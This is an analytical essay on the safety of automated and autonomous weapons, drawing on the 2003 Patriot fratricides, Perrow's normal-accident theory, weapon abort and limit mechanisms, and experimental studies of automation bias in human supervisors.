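Neither these distances nor Janes's 2026 description of the Hornet includes an error rate. To estimate the risk of a wrongful attack, an army would need to know how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, and how far smoke, decoys and camouflage raise that rate. It would have to repeat the measurement as the enemy changed its disguises, because new decoys may deceive a network that correctly ignored earlier ones.

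### One fault in every copy

When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed that the software couldn't handle the date line. Scharre uses the case to show how software can react unexpectedly to its surroundings. The case also shows that eight aircraft don't provide much redundancy if they share a fault and encounter its trigger together.

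Mechanical parts can share a weakness too. After the Lohatlha accident, the board of inquiry found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of that type. A pin had already failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa, according to Semono. Wear usually breaks parts at different times, so the first failure can warn other users, whereas a software fault with a common trigger may make every copy fail on the same day, without such a warning.

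Backups fail in the same way if they share a weakness with the system they protect. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. Likewise, two weapons that check each other's targets with the same software may make the same mistake.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them. These systems are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they follow from the way the system works.

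His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. The reactor shut itself down, but its core still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck, and its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed 8 minutes to find the closed valve and 2 hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Some of their actions in the meantime made things worse.

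Each fault was simple, and the operators could have dealt with any one of them. But faults can combine in too many ways for testers to try them all. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and more than 166 million groups of three. Software adds faults of its own. Scharre reports that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

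According to Perrow, good management can't solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite approaches. Tight coupling requires central control so that people react at once and in the same way, but complexity requires the people on the spot to use their own judgment, because only they can see what is happening.

Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. Any event with a chance above zero becomes nearly certain if one waits long enough, but a commander needs to know whether that means ten years or ten thousand. The theory is still useful for design. If people can't find every dangerous combination in advance, they should slow the spread of failures and limit the damage each one can do.

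Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They studied groups that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the crews of American aircraft carriers. These organisations defer to experienced operators, study near misses, and can shift authority between headquarters and the people on the spot as the situation requires. If the researchers are right, Perrow's two kinds of management can coexist.

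The US Navy's submarine losses provide the best figures on how much strict safety checks can reduce accidents. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 more submarines by 2003, but it lost only the USS Scorpion, which had not been certified under the programme. Submarine technology also changed over those decades, so the improvement can't all be attributed to SUBSAFE, but Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents in the same period.

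Scharre doubts that many countries and many branches of their armed forces could apply such standards to all autonomous weapons. High-reliability organisations also depend partly on experienced people who will depart from the procedure when it stops making sense, and nobody can do this for a weapon that runs unsupervised. But much of SUBSAFE consists of checks made before a submarine leaves port, and a military could apply those checks to an uncrewed weapon.

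### Decisions made before anyone fires

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both theories concentrate on how militaries run a system once they have it, although officials and contractors make many of the decisions that determine its safety before then. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that places 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage of design.

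Militaries have usually bought software using the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and testing comes near the end. By the time operators try the system, it is too late or too expensive to change much. Ding describes three ways this model causes accidents.

One source of failure is a confusing display. The USS Vincennes's crew had to work out from changing numbers whether Flight 655 was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, was an engineer at RCA, which built the ship's Aegis system. He pressed for the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers objected that the screen had little space, that operators might get too much information, and that the radar might not measure the change accurately. His supervisor also said that the navy had never asked for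 it. Jaffe recalled that the navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

Developers may also miss a danger because they don't know how crews will use the system. At Dhahran, none of the software developers expected a Patriot battery to run for 100 hours. Third, everybody may know about a problem, but correcting it would mean redesigning the system. The Patriot's radio identification of friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises before it did so in Iraq in 2003.

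Ding argues that neither older theory explains the Dhahran accident. It wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because engineers understood the cause and had written a correction. Ding adds that the army couldn't have prevented it by improving its culture or structure, since the problem was the gap between the people who wrote the software and those who used it.

The second claim goes too far. Slow purchasing explains why the fault existed, but soldiers died from it because the army mishandled it after learning of it. The army had the Israeli data two weeks before the deaths and could have calculated the 20-hour limit with a single multiplication, but it sent its units a warning too vague to act on. An organisation that studied near misses would probably have done the calculation and told every crew to restart daily.

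Ding studies three sets of accidents and one success, the software that the US Air Force developed together with its users and relied on during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He chose accidents that other scholars had already explained by complexity or poor training, which makes them a harder test of his theory. But four cases are too few to measure how much the waterfall model raises the accident rate, and Ding accepts that several causes overlap in each.

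Operators often make up for what the developers left unfinished. Patriot operators had to step in when the software couldn't handle a situation. If a military removes the operators but keeps the software, those situations will still arise.

### The person as a fail-safe

Scharre distinguishes three jobs a person can do in an attack. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs to hit anything, such as steering it. As a moral agent, they judge whether the attack is justified. As a fail-safe, they stop the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. Machines may take over the steering without much loss, but Scharre thinks the other two jobs are far harder to automate.

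The crew of an American F-15E did all three over Serbia on 17 April 1999. They had launched an AGM-130 at the supposed position of a radar. A crew member steers this weapon by watching video from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the weapon in a field and steered it several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

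The officer noticed that something was wrong, understood what it was, had time to act, and had a working means of diverting the weapon. Without all four, a person can't serve as a fail-safe. The crew at Dhahran didn't notice that anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island noticed many signs of trouble, including some of the 2,000 alarms in the control room, but didn't understand what was happening. At Lohatlha there was no time to act.

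Since all four conditions have to hold, the chances multiply. If each holds nine times in ten when the ones before it have held, the person stops the failure in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about two cases in three. If the time available falls to nothing, the whole product is zero, however alert and well trained the person is. Raising one factor from 0.9 to 1 would only lift the total to 0.73, so better training can't compensate for a bad display and an unreliable radio link.

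A person can also make matters worse by intervening. When the air-speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over. The aircraft was flying normally, but they misread its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. A weapon is usually easier to stop safely because it can stop firing, while someone has to keep flying an aircraft after the automation stops. The exception is a weapon defending people against an attack, because those people may die while it is switched off.

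The Patriot's record in 2003 partly supports the fail-safe argument. People didn't prevent the first shootdown, but they took the batteries off automatic fire afterwards. The second shootdown happened despite that precaution. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody died in that incident, but a safety system should not depend on the targets to disable the weapon.

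C-RAM, an American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells, has both automatic and human safeguards. Its software blocks fire in the area around any friendly aircraft, which it can track more precisely than a person could. An operator then confirms that the object is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is nearby. Scharre argues that pausing for this check also loosens the coupling that Perrow warned about, because one wrong shot doesn't automatically lead to the next.

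### Ways to stop a weapon

*Abort commands* let an operator destroy, divert or switch off a weapon after launch. Of the methods described here, only these let an operator respond to something nobody expected, like the steeple. The operator needs a working link, a view of the target, and enough time. Diverting a weapon also requires somewhere harmless to send it. The officer over Serbia had such a place, but a crew attacking the middle of a city may not.

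*Self-destruction* doesn't need a communications link. A timer or another trigger destroys the weapon if it hasn't found a target by a set point, so it doesn't keep searching or lie armed in a field. But this doesn't stop the weapon from attacking the wrong target before then. Its debris can also fall on whatever is below, and if the mechanism fails, it leaves an unexploded warhead behind.

*Time limits* reduce the number of objects that a weapon can encounter. At its top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, a Harpy can fly 31 kilometres from its launcher in ten minutes, which puts about 3,000 square kilometres within reach. In 20 minutes it can fly 62 kilometres, which puts about 12,000 square kilometres within reach. Halving the time therefore cuts the reachable area to a quarter. A time limit does not affect what is inside that area while the weapon is flying.

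*Area limits* address the same problem directly, but only if the weapon can determine its position correctly. If an enemy feeds it false position data, it may leave the permitted area while its computer records that it is still inside. Civilians may also enter an area that was clear at launch, for example when a bus drives into it.

*Limits on target type* can bar a weapon from attacking people, or anything except radars. Scharre considers a weapon that attacks only radars or tanks less dangerous to civilians than one that attacks people. But this limit relies on the same software that may be failing. If the software mistakes a weather radar for a military one, a rule that permits attacks only on military radars won't protect it.

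*Ammunition limits* are the most dependable safeguard, because a weapon can't fire more rounds than it carries. In the earlier example, 50 faulty weapons with 20 rounds each caused 1,000 wrongful engagements when nobody could stop them. With 4 rounds each, they would cause 200. But a gun with 4 rounds can't defeat 8 incoming missiles. The limit also doesn't prevent the first wrongful shot, and one missile can destroy an airliner.

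*Automatic shutdown* takes effect when the link to the operator fails. Scharre describes three possible rules for an uncrewed vehicle that has lost contact, and only the strictest prevents it from choosing any new targets.

| Rule when the link fails | Attacks targets a person has already approved | Uses lethal force to defend itself | Attacks new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
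| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the fail-safe rule permits attacks on approved targets, so it doesn't prevent an attack if someone learns after the link fails that one of them is wrong. Shutting the weapon down completely when the link fails would prevent this, but it would also let an enemy disable the weapon with a jammer. Despite its name, the fail-deadly rule may sometimes be less risky for friendly troops, Scharre notes, for instance if they depend on the weapon for protection.

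A weapon that stops responding to commands is a problem even if it never fires again, because friendly troops have to keep away from it. Scharre compares it to a guard dog that no longer obeys. The weapon closes off an area much as a minefield does, except that it may be able to move.

### A link can be jammed or hacked

Operators need a communications link to send an abort command, but an enemy can exploit that link. Jamming can block the command, and a successful hacker might redirect the weapon. Removing the link prevents hacking through it but also makes it impossible to recall the weapon.

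A short calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let r be the chance that the weapon fails on a mission in a way that recall could stop, a the chance that the recall works, and H the harm it would prevent. Let q be the chance that an enemy takes over the weapon through the link, and G the harm this would do. The link lowers expected harm if

r·a·H > q·G.

Suppose the weapon fails on 1 mission in 1,000 and recall works half the time. Suppose also that an enemy takes over the link on 1 mission in 10,000, and that a hijacked weapon does three times as much harm as recall would prevent. The left side is then 0.0005H and the right side 0.0003H, so the link is worth having. If heavy jamming cuts the chance of a successful recall to 1 in 10, the left side falls to 0.0001H and the link does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and q is especially hard to estimate because a military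 may not know that an enemy has found a way in.

Scharre thinks it will usually be better to keep the link. He calls it "a strange choice" to make a weapon fully autonomous for fear of hacking. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and without a link nobody could regain control of the weapon. The case for a link is therefore stronger than the formula suggests, because a recall can also end some attacks by hackers who got in another way.

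Designers can choose something between an open link and no link. Scharre points out that capable militaries can keep some jam-resistant communications over short distances and at low data rates, which is enough for someone in a nearby aircraft to receive a picture and approve a target. If the link accepted only an abort command, a hijacker could abort the attack but not redirect the weapon. But an operator who received no picture would have to learn from another source that the weapon needed stopping.

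### Control before launch

Scharre describes control over an automated system as the ability to predict what it will do and to correct it when the prediction is wrong. Without a communications link to the weapon, its user can only predict. Limits on time, area, targets and ammunition make prediction easier because fewer things can happen within them. These limits also keep working if every operator is asleep or out of contact.

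Human control doesn't require a sophisticated weapon. The HARM, an anti-radar missile, has a short flight, so its crew can check the surroundings of the chosen radar before launch and hold fire if the radar stands among houses.

The limits preserve more control when the commander can better predict what will enter the area, as with a ship's automatic gun. Scharre gives undersea warfare as an example of a setting without civilians, where a military could already use a suitably restricted autonomous weapon lawfully. But the limits can't reflect events after launch, so if a ceasefire begins two minutes into a ten-minute flight, a weapon without a communications link will keep searching for the remaining eight minutes.

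## Why human supervisors miss machine errors

Armed forces often choose human supervision as a compromise between full human control and none. The machine acts quickly, and a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Unlike limits set before launch, supervision works only if that person is alert, understands what the weapon is doing and is willing to overrule it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned having people supervise automated systems. She wrote that designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, but then ask people to watch the machine and do whatever the designers couldn't automate. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or from more data, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Operators who seldom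 do the job by hand also lose the skill they need when the automation fails.

Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of a new system still have skills from manual control, which their successors will lack. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in. Twenty years later, the US Army's Patriot crews ran into most of these problems in combat.

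### Two modes and a habit of trust

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, thinks the automatic mode's main defect is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence a decision before the missile launches.

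The army's first instructions told crews not to use automatic mode, and Hawley's early studies supported that rule for targeting aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army came home confident in the system. It then cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

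Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recalls that a member of the army's inquiry later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, and he admits that researchers in his field are good at predicting which errors will occur but bad at predicting how many or when.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired a missile in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force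 Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

According to the inquiry, the crew agreed with the computer and launched the missile themselves, with about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to fire. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the jet. In 10 seconds the crew could do little but trust the display or refuse to fire, but in a minute they could have asked a neighbouring unit about the track.

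The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, several of which had little to do with supervision:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could meet them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its cockpit instruments didn't reveal.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
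- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery.
- The people who planned the aircraft's route hadn't allowed for the Patriot positions.

The inquiry also blamed the rules for firing, misleading instructions to aircrew, and training that taught missile crews to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command emphasised the failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working IFF reply from the aircraft would have prevented the shot even if the crew supervised the computer poorly.

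### "Bring your launchers to ready"

When units put their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. But the precaution gave the order to make a launcher ready two meanings:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires if the operator approves |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless the operator stops it |

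Like Scharre, Hawley attributes the loss of the US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April to a false missile track. He adds that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found the jet, flown by Nathan White.

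US Central Command published a different version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, two batteries and the headquarters each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Their matching reports made them all "increasingly confident", and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

In Hawley's version, the director didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, and nobody intended to fire. In Central Command's version, people meant to fire and trusted a wrong identification. The accident is good evidence that supervisors failed to catch a machine error, but it's unclear from the public record how they failed.

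An army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The crew of the Patriot that locked on to an American F-16 between the two shootdowns had left the system on automatic while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), so nobody was supervising it.

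### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were fratricides. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

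The rate also combines different results for two kinds of target. When the system reported a ballistic missile and a unit fired, the report was right nine times out of ten. The only time a unit fired at a reported anti-radiation missile, the report was wrong. Crews who had seen the system identify ballistic missiles correctly had no reason to trust it as much with anti-radiation missiles, but their training didn't distinguish between the two.

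The Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 of the coalition's 41,000 flights. That rate is closer to what a pilot would want to know before taking off. The 18 per cent is more useful to an operator whose screen recommends a shot, because it measures how often the shots people allowed were wrong.

Hawley traces the losses to what he calls undisciplined automation. The designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The army assumed operators would make up for this but never tested the assumption. It trained them in fixed drills and put inexperienced people in key positions, in a culture of trusting the system "without question".

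The Defense Science Board partly supports this explanation. It also found too much automation and too much trust for the conditions of the war, but it listed the poor performance of the encrypted IFF first, followed by the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. Hawley had access to classified findings and knew the system exceptionally well, but no one can tell from two accidents with so many causes how much each cause contributed.

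### Attention fades when nothing happens

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had studied the problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The participants missed more jumps after the first half hour.

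The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot units, which engaged targets 11 times in 30 days. At that rate, a typical unit would fire about once every 109 days. Machine errors that called for a veto were even rarer.

Fading attention doesn't explain the Tornado case very well, though. The crew saw the track, queried it and responded within the time they had. They missed the computer's error about the track, which nothing on the screen flagged. A more alert operator seeing the same symbol might have fired sooner.

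### Knowing the numbers but not what they mean

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, divides awareness of a situation into noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects this awareness. Volunteers took part in a simulated driving task that involved choosing routes. The computer's role in the choice ranged from none to full control. The computer then failed, and the volunteers had to choose for themselves.

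People who had worked with automation took longer to decide after it failed, and the delay was longest after full automation. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mostly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching a solution. A supervisor may therefore read every number on the screen correctly and still be unprepared to take over.

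A Patriot operator who takes over from the computer has to work out where each aircraft is, which route it should be flying and whether the computer's output makes sense. This was already difficult at the battery that shot down the Tornado, because its communications equipment hadn't arrived. Automation therefore doesn't explain everything the crew didn't know.

### Skills that people lose or never learn

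In its briefing on the 2003 accidents, the army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied", Government Executive reported.

Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use software that assists them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the software, the share in which experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

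These doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations before the software arrived. Many Patriot operators never had comparable experience. Hawley says the army moved people out of the job before they became proficient, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Refresher courses, which can restore a lost skill, are less useful to someone who has never directed an air battle without the computer.

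### Forgetting what an order will do

If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the tactical director expected a machine in one mode to behave as it would in another, and was neither bored nor too trusting. Psychologists call this mistake "mode confusion", and even a fully alert expert can make it, particularly when someone else chose the setting.

The standby precaution made the mistake more likely because "ready" only prepared a battery to fire in one mode but gave it permission to fire in the other. Using separate commands for the two actions would have helped more than telling crews to be careful. A headquarters screen showing each battery's mode next to the order would also have given the director a chance to notice the mistake.

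### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias takes two forms. People fail to act because the machine didn't alert them, or they follow its advice even though better evidence contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both forms in 80 students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right.

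The students had gauges that showed the correct information throughout. When the aid failed to point out an event, those who relied on it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, only about 35 per cent rejected the advice.

Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent people from missing machine errors. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it was running normally. Many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

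*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment with a task closer to Patriot's. In it, 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A soldier who has taken one short course on AI might therefore be more likely to rely on it too much than one who has taken none. But the study didn't assign people their AI experience, so other differences between these groups could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public rather than air-defence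 operators, so the pattern may not hold for operators.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments, with 558 participants in total, that simulated the decision to kill. Participants briefly saw aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they chose again.

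The researchers first showed participants pictures of the civilian victims of air strikes and asked them to take the task seriously. When the robot disagreed, participants still reversed their decision in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Some deference was reasonable, because participants knew that their memory of a fleeting image was unreliable and nobody told them that the robot was guessing. The greater worry is that the result suggests people will defer to a machine with little evidence that it is reliable.

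Even doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses follow its bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for those who saw correct advice.

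If a machine's recommendations are right 999 times in 1,000 and a person's objections are right half the time, the person should usually defer to the machine. Deferring becomes a bias when a person trusts the machine in cases where it has not proved reliable because it has proved reliable in others. Patriot crews did this when they trusted the same computer equally with Scuds and with anti-radiation missiles.

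### How many errors do supervisors catch?

The earlier comparison of risks assumed that a careful operator stops 80 per cent of wrong shots (v = 0.8). In the experiment with students, the corresponding figure was about 35 per cent, even with accurate gauges on hand. For the airline pilots with the false fire warning, it was zero. In Holbrook's experiments, people kept their first choice in about 33 to 42 per cent of disagreements, though some of those first choices were wrong.

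A supervisor who catches only 35 per cent of wrongful shots can still be useful. On the invented quiet patrol, where 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, this supervisor would prevent about 350 wrongful shots per 100,000 tracks, compared with 799 for the careful operator, and would still cause about 9 missed threats. If both errors are equally bad, the supervisor does more good than harm unless the machine fires at fewer than about 1 in 3,800 harmless tracks. For the careful operator, the threshold was 1 in 8,600. Poor supervision is therefore a reason to remove the supervisor only when the machine very rarely fires at harmless tracks or when hostile tracks are common.

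*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while it worked, but made people perform worse when it failed. These losses were most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. Patriot did this in both of its modes, since even in semi-automatic mode the computer classified the target and proposed the engagement.

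The pattern may not hold in every workplace. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Trained crews who know their plant may handle automation better than students who have only just started using it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI systems working together outperformed people alone, but did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to lower performance relative to the better one when that was the AI, and raise it when that was the person. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as firing a weapon does.

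This is strong evidence against the assumption that adding a person always improves accuracy. It is weaker evidence about repeated failures, because the experiments mostly scored each answer separately. A supervisor who makes the average decision slightly worse may still stop a weapon after its first wrongful shot and prevent the next 19.

### From the laboratory to an air-defence crew

Most of these experiments differ from combat in ways that could raise or lower the number of errors people miss. The participants risk nothing and usually work alone, whereas a crew can include somebody who objects. Real operators have longer training and can learn over months how a system tends to behave.

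Other differences suggest that errors would be harder to catch in combat. Researchers have to make a machine fail within an hour or so to have something to measure. A weapon may run for months without an error, which gives its crew more reason to relax. Crews are also tired and frightened, and refusing a shot could kill them. The experiments are better evidence that people often miss errors than of how often a crew would miss them in combat, so a figure such as 35 per cent does not belong in a safety case for a real weapon.

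After the war, the army upgraded Patriot's software to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns, and a unit trained for months to test it. Hawley, who evaluated the human side of that test, found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He thinks the unit's poor training also made the test a weak guide to the new equipment. The problem isn't confined to one service or to old computers. In the more recent Gettysburg case, navy investigators blamed rushed training as well as failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

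### What can make supervision better?

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. It was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

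The army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, described in *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It replaces the improvised use of standby and requires the operator's explicit consent to each engagement, so an order to prepare can't also serve as permission to fire. But Weapon Safe would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did consent to the engagement.

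**Training on difficult cases** addresses misplaced trust more directly. The army added situations like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to query the system about its classifications. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that engineering students who had met automation failures during training later checked a decision aid's advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong recommendation.

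Hawley's team also tried training soldiers from a working Patriot unit through repeated practice on hard problems with expert feedback. The results were positive, but the army mostly bought the training equipment and left its teaching method unchanged. It also kept rotating people out of the job too soon. In a later test of the system, the Pentagon's testing director found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the army's training standard provided, Armed Forces Journal reported. Training may work, but only if a military is willing to keep people in the same post for years.

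**Better displays** reduce mode confusion and spare the operator calculations, such as working out whether an aircraft is climbing. They can also show why the computer chose a classification. A display that read "anti-radiation missile, criteria met by many descending aircraft" might have made the crew that shot down the Tornado hesitate, but it could not have shown them that the aircraft's IFF was broken.

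**Independent information** gives operators a reason to disagree with the machine. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, two batteries seemed to confirm each other, but they used the same type of radar and software. If one cause misled both, the second report made the error more convincing without providing new evidence. The army considered giving each battalion a larger command post, similar to the combat centre on an Aegis cruiser, to provide a wider view of the airspace. The Vincennes had such a centre and still shot down an airliner, so more people and screens don't guarantee that operators will catch an error.

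Rules about where friendly aircraft may fly are another independent way to identify them, because they don't depend on a working transponder. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. Such corridors work only if pilots, planners and missile crews all use the same map. Government Executive reported that the Tornado had missed a cleared zone, whereas the Ministry of Defence says it followed the published heights and speeds. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command also recommended an IFF check with a ground controller after every take-off. That check could have revealed the fault hours before any Patriot operator had to identify the aircraft.

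**Active tasks for the operator** could address the problem Endsley and Kiris found with passive watching. Operators could classify some tracks themselves while the computer handled the rest, or record a judgment before seeing the computer's. However, Holbrook's participants made their own judgment first, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Airport scanners occasionally add a picture of a fake weapon to the scan of a bag to keep staff alert. An air-defence crew could practise on fake tracks in the same way, but only if a separate lock kept those tracks from triggering a real launch.

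Each of these takes time, staff or both. They are better suited to a patrol where a crew has a minute to decide than to a missile attack that allows 4 seconds.

### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley writes that current systems occupy what the design specialist Donald Norman calls a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. These systems are too unreliable to leave alone, but good enough that the people supervising them lose attention and skill. He expects weapons to stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

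Full automation is safe only if the software is reliable, and removing the operator does not make unreliable software more reliable. The tendency of supervisors to miss errors is therefore not enough reason to remove them.

Suppose a crew working by hand would wrongly fire at 1 harmless track in 1,000, and a machine alone at 1 in 500. With a supervisor who catches 35 per cent of its errors, the machine would wrongly fire at about 1 in 770. Supervised control would then be more dangerous than manual control, but safer than leaving the same machine unsupervised. If engineers improved the machine to 1 in 2,000, it would make fewer of these errors than the manual crew even without a supervisor. Adding one would then reduce harm only if the errors the supervisor caught would have done more harm than the supervisor's delays and mistaken vetoes.

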